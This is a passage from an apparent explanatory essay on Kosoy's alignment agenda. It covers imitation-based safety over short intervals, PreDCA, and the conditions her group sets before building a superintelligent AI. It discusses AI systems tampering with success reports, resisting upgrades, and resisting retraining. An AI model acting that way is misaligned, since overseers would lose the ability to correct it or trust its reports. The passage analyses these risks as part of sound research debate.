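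The short intervals matter because Ruth would want help mainly with tasks she expects to fail at. Over the whole task, most paths that end in a report of success might be ones where somebody tampered with the report. This is less likely over the next hour, because she rarely expects to fail in that time.

Such an AI would also find it hard to resist an upgrade, because it would have to resist in a way that resembles something Ruth might have done and that ends with her reporting good progress. But it would be weaker than an AI that simply pursued its goal, and Kosoy concedes that it might not keep up with an unaligned competitor, though it might still be good enough for some purposes.

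She suggested combining the principle with PreDCA to keep the AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance. The principle would help less if the definition of the user were wrong, because the AI would then measure harm by the wrong person's standards. But if the check relied on reports that Ruth typed in herself, it wouldn't depend on the formula that finds her, so it might catch some of that formula's errors.

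### When anyone should build it

If mistakes can't be reliably corrected, it matters a great deal who decides that the theory is ready. For this reason, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide this alone. The post adds that the usual method of releasing a system and fixing whatever goes wrong stops working once an AI can resist retraining, and that a superintelligent AI might behave unpredictably if the truth lay outside everything it could represent. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to help when the truth is too complex to represent fully, but it doesn't fix a confused definition of the goal.

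Kosoy replied in 2026 for herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might see it differently. She hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a successor, but only under certain conditions. The theory must be far more developed than it is now. Researchers must have reduced its assumptions to a simple, intuitive core, worked out what they imply, and connected them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They must also have tested the assumptions on scaled-down models, using tools from the theory to inspect the models' internals. Finally, waiting for even stronger evidence must have become infeasible because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

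On acting alone, she wrote that the group wants thoughtful criticism and would vocally support a global moratorium that also applied to itself. Without such a moratorium, the group doesn't commit to waiting for an academic consensus "that will never come".

These conditions are stricter than feared in the post, since the last one adds to the others rather than replacing them. But nobody outside the group has to agree that the group has met them, and the group would be deciding when other projects' progress gave it the strongest reasons to judge its own theory favourably.
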